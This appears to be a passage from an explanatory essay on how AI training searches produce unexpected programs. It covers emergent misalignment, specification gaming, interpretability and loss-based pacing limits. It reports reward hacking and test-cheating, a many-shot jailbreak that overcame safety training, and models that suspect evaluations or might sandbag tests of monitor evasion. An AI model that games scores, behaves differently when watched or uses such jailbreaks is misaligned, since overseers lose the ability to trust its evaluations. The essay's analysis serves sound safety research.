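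A model that gives bad advice only about medicine would fit the medical examples just as well as a broadly misaligned one. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues asked why training does not produce the narrow model. They first tried adding good advice on other subjects to the training data, but the model either became broadly misaligned or failed to learn to give bad medical advice. They got a narrow model only when they penalised it for changing its answers on other subjects.

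For the same size of change to the weights, the broad program achieved a lower loss on the medical examples than the narrow one. It was also more stable, in that random noise in the weights damaged its performance less. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model, it drifted towards broad misalignment.

These measurements fit well with the experiments on random weights. If random changes to a program's weights barely alter its behaviour, many neighbouring settings of the weights must produce much the same behaviour. Simple functions are common among random weights for the same reason, because many settings produce them. "Give bad advice" is simpler than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", at least for a model that already has a general idea of bad advice.

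In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found signs of such an idea inside GPT-4o. They compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. The fine-tuning strengthened a pattern that, in ordinary text, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

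This is hard to explain if training picks a goal more or less at random from a vast space, since a random goal would have no reason to resemble a stock villain from human fiction. The resemblance fits Gyges's view that new systems are built out of human material. The bundling of traits can also help engineers, because a little good data has wide effects too.

But the result counts equally against the view that training produces only what it rewards. The engineers trained the model on examples of code, and it began expressing opinions about enslaving humanity. The wording of the examples also affected the result, in a way that few engineers would have thought to check. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model that became more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tests. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most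 of the wider misalignment disappeared.

### Whether anyone predicted these results

The preference for simple functions was partly predicted. Before Valle Pérez and colleagues ran their experiment, two of them had helped to derive a general limit on how often a random input to a simple process can produce a complicated output:

$$P(x) \le 2^{-aK(x)+b}$$

Here K(x) is roughly the length of the shortest description of the output x, and a and b depend on the process. The limit had already worked for RNA folding. It implied that any functions networks strongly favoured would be simple, but it could not show that networks strongly favoured any functions.

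The CoinRun result was also partly expected. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described an agent that fails in nearly the same way, by learning to seek red things instead of doors. They argued that training could produce the wrong goal, but they did not predict which wrong goal or how often this would happen.

Hardly anyone seems to have expected emergent misalignment. Betley's team found it while studying something else. Before publishing, they showed AI safety researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, which the researchers rated as very surprising. Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome". He thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that networks were tying good traits together.

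The persona and simplicity explanations came after the results, and they would be more convincing if someone used them to predict the results of new fine-tuning experiments. Marty and colleagues came closest to predicting which program training would produce, but they already knew the candidates because they had built the colours, shapes and watermarks into the pictures themselves.

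## How often a search returns something its designers did not expect

Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who found it, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often searches produce surprising results. Researchers have long told each other stories about such results at conferences, and two papers have collected some of the best.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from a field where computers copy designs with random changes and keep the ones that score best. Lehman, Clune and colleagues wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Those who contributed the chosen stories became co-authors.

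The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), covers the rest of machine learning. It has 26 accounts from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. In some cases the team went back to the researchers for details. They left out most tests staged to see whether a model will misbehave.

Both teams checked the stories mainly by getting them from someone who was there. This prevents exaggeration through retelling, but it relies on the witness's memory, and some of the experiments were decades old.

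### Five cases

The most famous example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Google DeepMind trained a program called AlphaGo partly by having it play against itself and rewarding it for winning. In 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In their second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

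The rule about the third and fourth lines came from human experience, and AlphaGo's reward did not depend on following it. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing itself. Over 40 days it found the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some with its own. So human convention was a fairly good but incomplete guide to what this search would find.

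In 1994, Karl Sims ran a search for virtual creatures that could move quickly over the ground. Each creature had a body made of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved its joints. The search varied bodies and networks together, and scored each creature by its average speed during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like wriggling, but the creatures grew tall and stiff and fell over, some with a somersault. Falling can earn a good score because the centre of a rigid 20-metre tower moves about 10 metres sideways when the tower topples, which averages one metre a second over the ten seconds.

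Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before timing began. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures improved nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole and tipped over head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

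Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury. They used a simulator to build a large stock of gaits, so that the damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked. The search rewarded speed, but it kept the fastest gait for every combination of the share of time each foot spent on the ground. The team assumed that the slot for 0% on all six feet would stay empty, since a robot can hardly walk without putting its feet down. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which a search for only the single fastest gait might never have found.

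In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran a search on a real circuit board instead of a simulator. Their program set the switches that connected the transistors. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25,000 cycles a second. To make the search find an unusual design, they removed the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the frequency. The score rewarded circuits for producing any signal, being close to the target frequency, and staying steady over samples of two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles.

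One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was unstable. The circuit was a radio that used metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Bird and Layzell had not considered those computers part of the experiment, and a simulation would have left them out.

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designed experiments with light. It randomly combined simulated versions of the equipment in his laboratory and calculated what each setup would do. It reported any setup that produced a certain kind of entanglement, a quantum link between particles, and added useful setups to the parts it could use in later designs. Krenn had allowed two crystals, each of which could make a pair of photons with three linked states, such as both red, both green or both blue. Two pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 joint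 states, so he took nine as the limit, but a week later the program had found a setup that produced ten.

Krenn had assumed that each crystal would make one pair. In the program's design, either crystal could make all four photons, and quantum mechanics allows a combination of the two possibilities. The photons could therefore also be linked by which crystal they came from. Krenn had assumed the limit of nine, but it was never part of the simulator. He didn't know that Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, and nobody had connected that technique with this kind of entanglement.

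The discovery also led Krenn's team to graph theory. They counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same sequence as the number of ways to split certain networks into pairs. Physicists have since used this connection to design new experiments, and several groups have observed some of the predicted effects.

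### Discoveries and loopholes

The same kind of search can produce a discovery or a loophole, depending on how well the score matches what people want. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and rewarded it for winning, so even a strange winning strategy was good Go. Sims wanted walking but rewarded speed, and the strange way of getting speed that his search found was useless to him.

A result may also surprise people because they expected something rare. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots with two wheels and two light sensors to see whether they would arrive at a textbook design for driving towards a light. Many reached the light by spinning along a curved path instead. An extremely large part of the search space produced spinning, while the textbook design needed a delicate balance and took up a tiny part. Someone who had measured the space first might have predicted the spinning,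 just as one can predict from measurements of random weights that networks will tend to compute simple functions.

The five cases show that a search can return a program its designers did not have in mind, though none of the programs was dangerous.

### Searching through written code

Some searches go through ordinary computer code, and one of them gives an idea of how rare good programs are. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a better training method, meaning the code that turns each gradient into a change to the weights. Each candidate was a list of statements that applied any of 45 mathematical functions to stored values. They estimate the number of possible programs as

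$$n_f^{\,l} \times n_v^{\,n_a l}$$

where $n_f$ is the number of functions, l the number of statements, $n_v$ the number of variables and $n_a$ the average number of inputs per statement. With ten statements, five variables and two inputs each, this gives $45^{10} \times 5^{20}$, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$ programs, before anyone chooses the constants.

Chen and colleagues tested more than two million random programs on a small training task. The best was still much worse than AdamW, a standard training method. If something never happens in n independent tries, then as a rule of thumb, its true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. So if the draws were independent, fewer than about 1.5 in a million programs drawn this way would match AdamW on that task.

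The guided search started with AdamW. It repeatedly picked two programs at random from a population of 1,000, copied the better one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only about a tenth of them, because most of the others did the same calculation as a program it had already tested. The guided search clearly beat a random search that used four times as much computing power.

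This comparison favors guided search, which started from a method that people had already developed. But that advantage does not explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues also ran a search that could change only the constants in AdamW, again with four times the computing power, and it did worse than the full guided search.

The result, after some simplification by hand, was a training method called Lion. For each weight, Lion blends the current slope with a running average of earlier ones. It then moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on whether the result is positive or negative, apart from a small adjustment that shrinks large weights. Lion cut the computation needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, but on some large language datasets it was not significantly better than AdamW. It was also less strange than Bird and Layzell's accidental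 radio, since people had already designed methods that use only the sign of the result.

The search for Lion had a problem similar to the one with the falling creatures. A program's score on the small task could keep rising while its performance on a task about 500 times larger got worse. Chen and colleagues looked for this in 50 runs and found that it began early in half of them.

Later systems use a language model to change the code, so the changes are more like those a programmer would make. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) worked on the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid you can choose without any three lying on a line. The card game Set is a small version in which the 81 cards are the points, and you can lay out at most 20 without a valid set among them. FunSearch's language model wrote functions that gave each point a priority, and other code used the priorities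 to build a collection of points and check it.

This search led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how big such collections can be. Alex Novikov, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that he had not expected it to work so well, because the language model was simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. The team also didn't know in advance whether the best collections had short descriptions. People then read the search's results, noticed a symmetry in one of the functions, and guessed that larger symmetric collections existed. They improved the search by restricting FunSearch to those.

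*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve (2025), the successor to FunSearch, worked on more than fifty unsolved problems in mathematics and beat the previous record on about one in five. This is a proper rate because it counts the failures too. However, it measures how often the search succeeded, and mathematicians may have expected some of the improvements.

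In AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure decides which earlier programs the language model sees. AgentDiscover, a system from October 2026, lets the model plan the search itself and look up past attempts in a database. Its programs would have placed first in seven past programming contests for humans. It also improved the best published bound on a much-studied mathematical inequality, though only in the fourth decimal place. Each of its main results comes from a single run, so small differences between systems may be due to luck.

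Farahbakhsh and colleagues also found that loopholes are common in shared scoring programs. They came across scoring flaws in at least five of the eleven standard tasks they took from earlier work. They did not check every scoring program thoroughly, so the true share may be higher. In one task, an output that was not a solution at all scored 0.926, while the exact right answer would have scored 0.727. They corrected the flaws they found and excluded the invalid results from their comparisons. A flawed scoring program leads to a surprise only if a search finds the flaw and nobody expected it to.

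### Why the stories do not give a rate

Dharna and colleagues collected stories that people had chosen for being surprising, so the stories cannot establish their conclusion that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". The team publicly asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so people whose searches had gone as expected had no reason to reply. The team also approached researchers who they thought might have a good story.

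We can't tell how common surprises are from a count of 26 without knowing how many experiments were run. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90, but that fraction measures only how selective the editors were. As with busy beavers, we can infer little about a typical program from a list of extreme cases.

The collections probably also leave out many surprises. Researchers who find a loophole usually close it, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues add that many scientists think surprise has no place in a paper because it is subjective. Other surprises go unnoticed because the score looks good. Krcah's creatures had hugely improved jumping scores, and he learned how they got them only by watching. The true rate of surprises could therefore be much higher or much lower than the stories suggest.

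Hindsight makes it hard to judge how surprising even a single result was. Readers may underestimate the surprise once someone has explained why tall creatures fall over. The people telling the stories may exaggerate it, because a story is better if the experts were astonished.

The collections are more useful as evidence that certain surprises recur. In 2024 Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed a rule that ended a trial whenever a simulated humanoid robot fell. Their search used a different method from Cully's but also produced a robot that moved with its feet almost entirely off the ground, by sliding on its hips. Reinforcement learning has also produced bodies that exploit their score much as Sims's falling towers did. Different methods probably find similar loopholes because of how people set up such tasks, so engineers have good reason to expect the same loopholes again.

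Companies' reports of misbehaviour, like the stories, don't show how often it happens. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These cases matter more than a falling tower, because capable agents can affect real systems and real people. But 19 cases in ten thousand tasks would be a far higher rate than 19 in ten billion. The count also covers only misbehaviour that somebody noticed and OpenAI published.

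### What a proper rate would need

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their searches surprise them. A survey would reach people who have no good story to tell, but it would still depend on their memories.

A better study would choose a set of searches before running them and report on all of them, including the unsurprising ones. Researchers have done this for particular outcomes. For example, Richard Lenski and colleagues ran many populations of small self-copying programs to see whether they would evolve the ability to compare two numbers. About half did, each in a different way, using from 17 to 43 instructions. The 50 runs of the Lion search are another example.

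To measure surprise, someone would also have to record what people expect before they see the results. Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, Betley's team did something close to this by having researchers rate possible findings. The forecasts should come from several people, because a result that surprises a beginner may not surprise an experienced researcher, who has better intuitions about what a search will do.

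Researchers would then have to inspect what each search produced, whatever its score, because checking only suspiciously good results would miss loopholes that earn ordinary scores. They would also have to count useful discoveries, harmless loopholes and harmful loopholes separately, since a high rate of useful surprises like Move 37 would be no cause for alarm.

The rate also needs a unit. A run of the Lion search generates at least 200,000 programs. If one of them surprises everybody, the rate is one per run or at most one in 200,000 programs, so surprises could seem common or rare depending on the unit. For questions of safety, the best unit is probably a program that engineers would have used.

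If a dangerous surprise occurs in one run out of 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs may be feasible with simple simulated creatures, but nobody can train 30,000 leading language models.

A measured rate might not apply to future searches, because better starting points sometimes prevent surprises. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play the video game Minecraft, beginning with networks that imitated recordings of people. An agent that began from a broad range of recordings learned to use a glitch that earned the reward for making a tool without making it. An agent that began from only the first few minutes of people's games did not learn to use the glitch. The researchers think this is because people reliably make basic tools in those minutes, so that agent already had a strong habit of making them properly.

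Stronger searches can also find loopholes that weaker ones miss. In 2024 Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play NetHack, a game set in a dungeon, with rewards based on a language model's judgments of what counts as progress. The task was to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down, and the agent was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, more often than any earlier agent. In fact it was staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations made nearby monsters change their appearance at random, and when one looked like the Oracle, the scoring code counted the task as done. Earlier agents had played under the same scoring code without finding this loophole, so a study of those agents would have measured its rate as zero.

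## Whether capability arrives before understanding

The NetHack agent's trick with the mould did no harm, because researchers worked out where its score came from before anyone relied on it. A similar surprise could do serious harm if people had already put the program in charge of something. So it matters a lot whether engineers understand what a program can do before they use it or only afterwards.

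### Search and design

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Search versus design* (2020) that search tends to produce capability before understanding. People who design a car or a database build it from parts and explain each part as they go. Flint calls these explanations stories, and a helpful story is both simple and accurate. For example, a programmer can think of a database as a table with rows, without considering which bits change in the computer's memory. These stories let other people check the parts one at a time. A search returns something that scored well but doesn't produce a story to explain it.

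Flint gives the example of a program that sorts whole numbers in a setting where one mistake would kill people. A network trained on unlimited examples might pass every test engineers tried, but any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and nothing would guarantee the network's behaviour beyond them. Flint would trust it only after taking it apart and working out what each piece did. By contrast, a hand-written sorting program may be only a few lines long, and a short proof can cover lists of every length.

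Flint expects trained programs to be hard to analyze because nearly all possible programs are tangled, so a search that doesn't reward clarity will return a tangled one. Like other counting arguments, this one has the weakness that training doesn't draw programs at random. The network that adds by rotating uses a fairly clear method, though its training didn't reward clarity. So researchers have to measure how tangled trained networks are.

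People also successfully use some things they don't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. By then, trials and long experience had shown that it was fairly safe, although doctors took until about 1980 to connect it with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. Testing can justify a lot of trust in something that behaves the same way in tests as in use and whose rare failures hurt only a few people at a time.

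The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argued in 2015 that testing an AI much smarter than people would be "essential, but not sufficient". Its example was Bird and Layzell's accidental radio. No amount of testing on a virtual circuit board would have revealed the radio, because the virtual board would have included only what the two researchers thought was relevant. Testers need to know something about how a search finds its solutions before they can know what to test for.

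MIRI wanted theory to come first, as it had in chess. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfectly, nearly half a century before Deep Blue beat the world champion. MIRI pointed out that nobody could yet explain how to program a computer to pursue a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible, even if the computer were the size of Jupiter. A brute-force search could find programs that predict what a sensor will show, but nobody knew how to find the part of such a program that represents carbon atoms. With language models, capability then came before theory.

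### Learning from examples in the prompt

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could pick up a task while it was running, without any change to its weights. A user could type a few examples, such as English words with their French translations, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern with a new word. Researchers call this in-context learning. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 that June, when nobody could explain how in-context learning worked.

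Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first detailed explanation in December 2021. They examined the inner workings of very small language models and found components they named induction heads. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a model reads the name "Dursley" as "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name appears twice. One component adds information to each token about the token before it, so "urs" is marked as coming after "D". When "D" appears again, the induction head finds the token with that mark and makes the model more likely to predict "urs" next.

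In March 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and the models' ability to use earlier text jumped in the same period. Single-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but for large models the evidence was only a correlation.

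Copying the rest of a name is also very different from translating a word. In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues found other components that carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". When they added this representation to an unrelated prompt, the model gave opposites. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two kinds of component in 12 models and found that learning from examples depended mainly on the ones that represent the task, especially in larger models, although many of these had started out as induction heads. So researchers took nearly two years to find the first partial explanation, and they were still correcting it after five.

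By then the ability had also turned out to be a weakness. In April 2024 Anthropic researchers showed that a prompt containing up to 256 invented exchanges, in which an assistant answers harmful requests, could get leading models to answer another harmful request despite their safety training. Adding examples made the attack work more often, just as it improves performance on harmless tasks. The attack needed very long prompts, which models had only recently begun to accept. In a small way, this ability fits all four of Elmore's claims, though the models of 2024 could not do much harm with it.

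### Sudden jumps

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, as GPT-3's arithmetic did. After seeing a few examples, the full model got 80% of three-digit additions right, while the next largest version, with 13 billion weights, got fewer than 10% right. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. They collected dozens of cases.

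Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten digits, that the model has the same chance p of getting each one right, and that the answer counts only if every digit is right. The chance of success is then $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
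| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A score that gives partial credit can rise steadily while an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the GPT-3 models' scores improved smoothly with size. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps in one large collection of tests.

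They were right about the scoring, but many real tasks are all-or-nothing too. A program that needs ten steps to break into a computer fails if it gets one wrong. For the computer's owner, the difference between a success rate of 0.1% and one of 35% is real. To predict this jump from a smooth curve, someone would have to know in advance which steps the break-in required and measure how well earlier models did each one.

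Test scores can also make steady progress look sudden. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores stay close to the guessing rate while most questions are too hard and level off near the top once most are easy, so they rise fastest in between.

Scoring does not explain every sudden improvement, however. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. That level was about the same for models of different sizes, and the pattern held even when answers could earn partial credit. Loss may therefore be a better guide than size to when an ability will appear, but researchers found these levels by looking at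 models that had already passed them.

### What the loss can predict

Loss itself is fairly easy to forecast. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A language model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where N is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". If the model has read "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss on that word is 0.69. If it gives 10%, the loss is 2.3.

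In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measures the loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. The record covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns only to predict text. These are some of the values, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them, along with the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that each one implies for the correct token:

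| Model or range | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

An improvement from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so over a passage of 1,000 tokens it makes the correct text about $10^{65}$ times as probable.

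Still, a rise from 40% to 47% doesn't suggest that a model will start solving famous problems in mathematics. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki on the next range: "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Pachocki adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Because he is chief scientist of the company running the search, his admission is strong evidence for Elmore's claim of ignorance, at least about what the next programs will be able to do.

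Loss also misses much of what happens after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and could do far more. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining, such as rewarding models for correct answers.

Even the loss has departed from its earlier trend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to OpenAI's figures for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown. They predict how a known method will perform with more computing power, but not when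 somebody will find a better one.

Some people doubt that the acceleration means much. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary research then came all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord is suspicious of how OpenAI measures loss, partly because recent models train more heavily on code. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 openly available models on code, web pages and other text, and found that results on the different kinds of text correlated strongly.

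Broad measures of ability that combine many tests do not show the same break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is poor evidence that abilities are improving seven times as fast.

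### What researchers understood by late 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. The standard view was that a network with fewer neurons than concepts packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The most famous example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the network again and concluded that researchers had misread the neuron, which responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

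Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. With newer design features, and no change in the network's size or training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them. Engineers had introduced those features to help deep layers learn, not to make them easier to interpret. This is evidence against Flint's expectation that a search that doesn't reward clarity will return something tangled.

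Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the evidence for language models is thinner. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if you count positive and negative activity separately. In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the team switched off all but the most active neurons for each token. Keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the loss by only 2.9%.

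That figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In one family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Following what a larger model does with each token therefore means examining more neurons, even if every neuron is clear.

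Anthropic researchers reached a partly similar conclusion in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) summarises Part 1's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, then tests neurons for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

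Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. An engineer who looked only at the models' lower test scores might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. MIRI worried about this sort of mistake in 2015, and in this case looking inside the models helped to catch it.

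Some researchers doubt that the field has made decisive progress. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because researchers who know what each neuron responds to may still not know what billions of them will do together.

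### Models that suspect a test

Recent language models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This can make tests misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of all tests. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, the tests will understate the problem by a factor of 25.

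These numbers are invented, apart from the 96%. A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, and in this case the suspicion was correct. Researchers would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. But the result weakens the assumption that makes testing useful, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both tests and training. He also expects existing methods of checking models, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to become less reliable. METR's evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities themselves are also becoming harder to measure.

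### Progress in small steps

Gyges and others answer that new systems closely resemble old ones, so engineers can learn about the next program by studying the current one. The history of in-context learning partly supports this. GPT-2 could already translate a little in 2019 when its prompt contained example pairs, so an attentive reader might have predicted GPT-3's in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues found the same kind of component in tiny models and large ones. Shone and Dunlap also found that models reuse neurons from pretraining when learning new behaviour in fine-tuning, so what researchers learn about a model still applies after further training.

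However, the steps are only small if researchers have time to study each one. Olsson's account of induction heads came 22 months after GPT-3. At its 2026 rate of decline, OpenAI's loss would fall by about 0.29 in 22 months, more than it fell between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Researchers would be explaining one generation of models while people used a much more capable one.

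The rate may not last. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, and the LessWrong user gw may be right that 2026 was a year of catching up. Interpretability could also speed up, since researchers can now use AI agents to run many experiments at once. The small-steps argument is strongest for components that new models share with old ones and weakest for abilities that appear only below some level of loss, because researchers cannot study those abilities in earlier models.

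The gap between capability and understanding depends partly on how long companies choose to study a model before they release it or train the next one. In late 2026, several companies began discussing limits.

### A limit based on loss

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They named no outside body to check compliance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, as one way to define such limits. Under his plan, companies would not cross a first limit until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping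 Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September.

The proposal tries to make capability wait for understanding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The following figures from Kaplan's post, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, compare OpenAI models on loss and on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

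| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o1 and o3 are more capable. A loss limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o1 and o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the number, for example by changing the training data or the test format. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z. Comparing companies is also difficult because each measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If a word contributes 2 to the loss as a single token, a model that splits it into two tokens may average only 1 per token without predicting the word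 any better. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe supports him, because it does not apply to programs trained to achieve long-term goals. A limit on loss alone would restrict the safer stage of training but not reinforcement learning.

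The limit might still slow progress. Ivanov estimates that open models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year on a broad index of ability, while the best open models gained 13.3. If leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and would have outside evaluators work inside the companies. But a model that detects signs of a test might deliberately do badly when evaluators measure how well it can evade monitoring.

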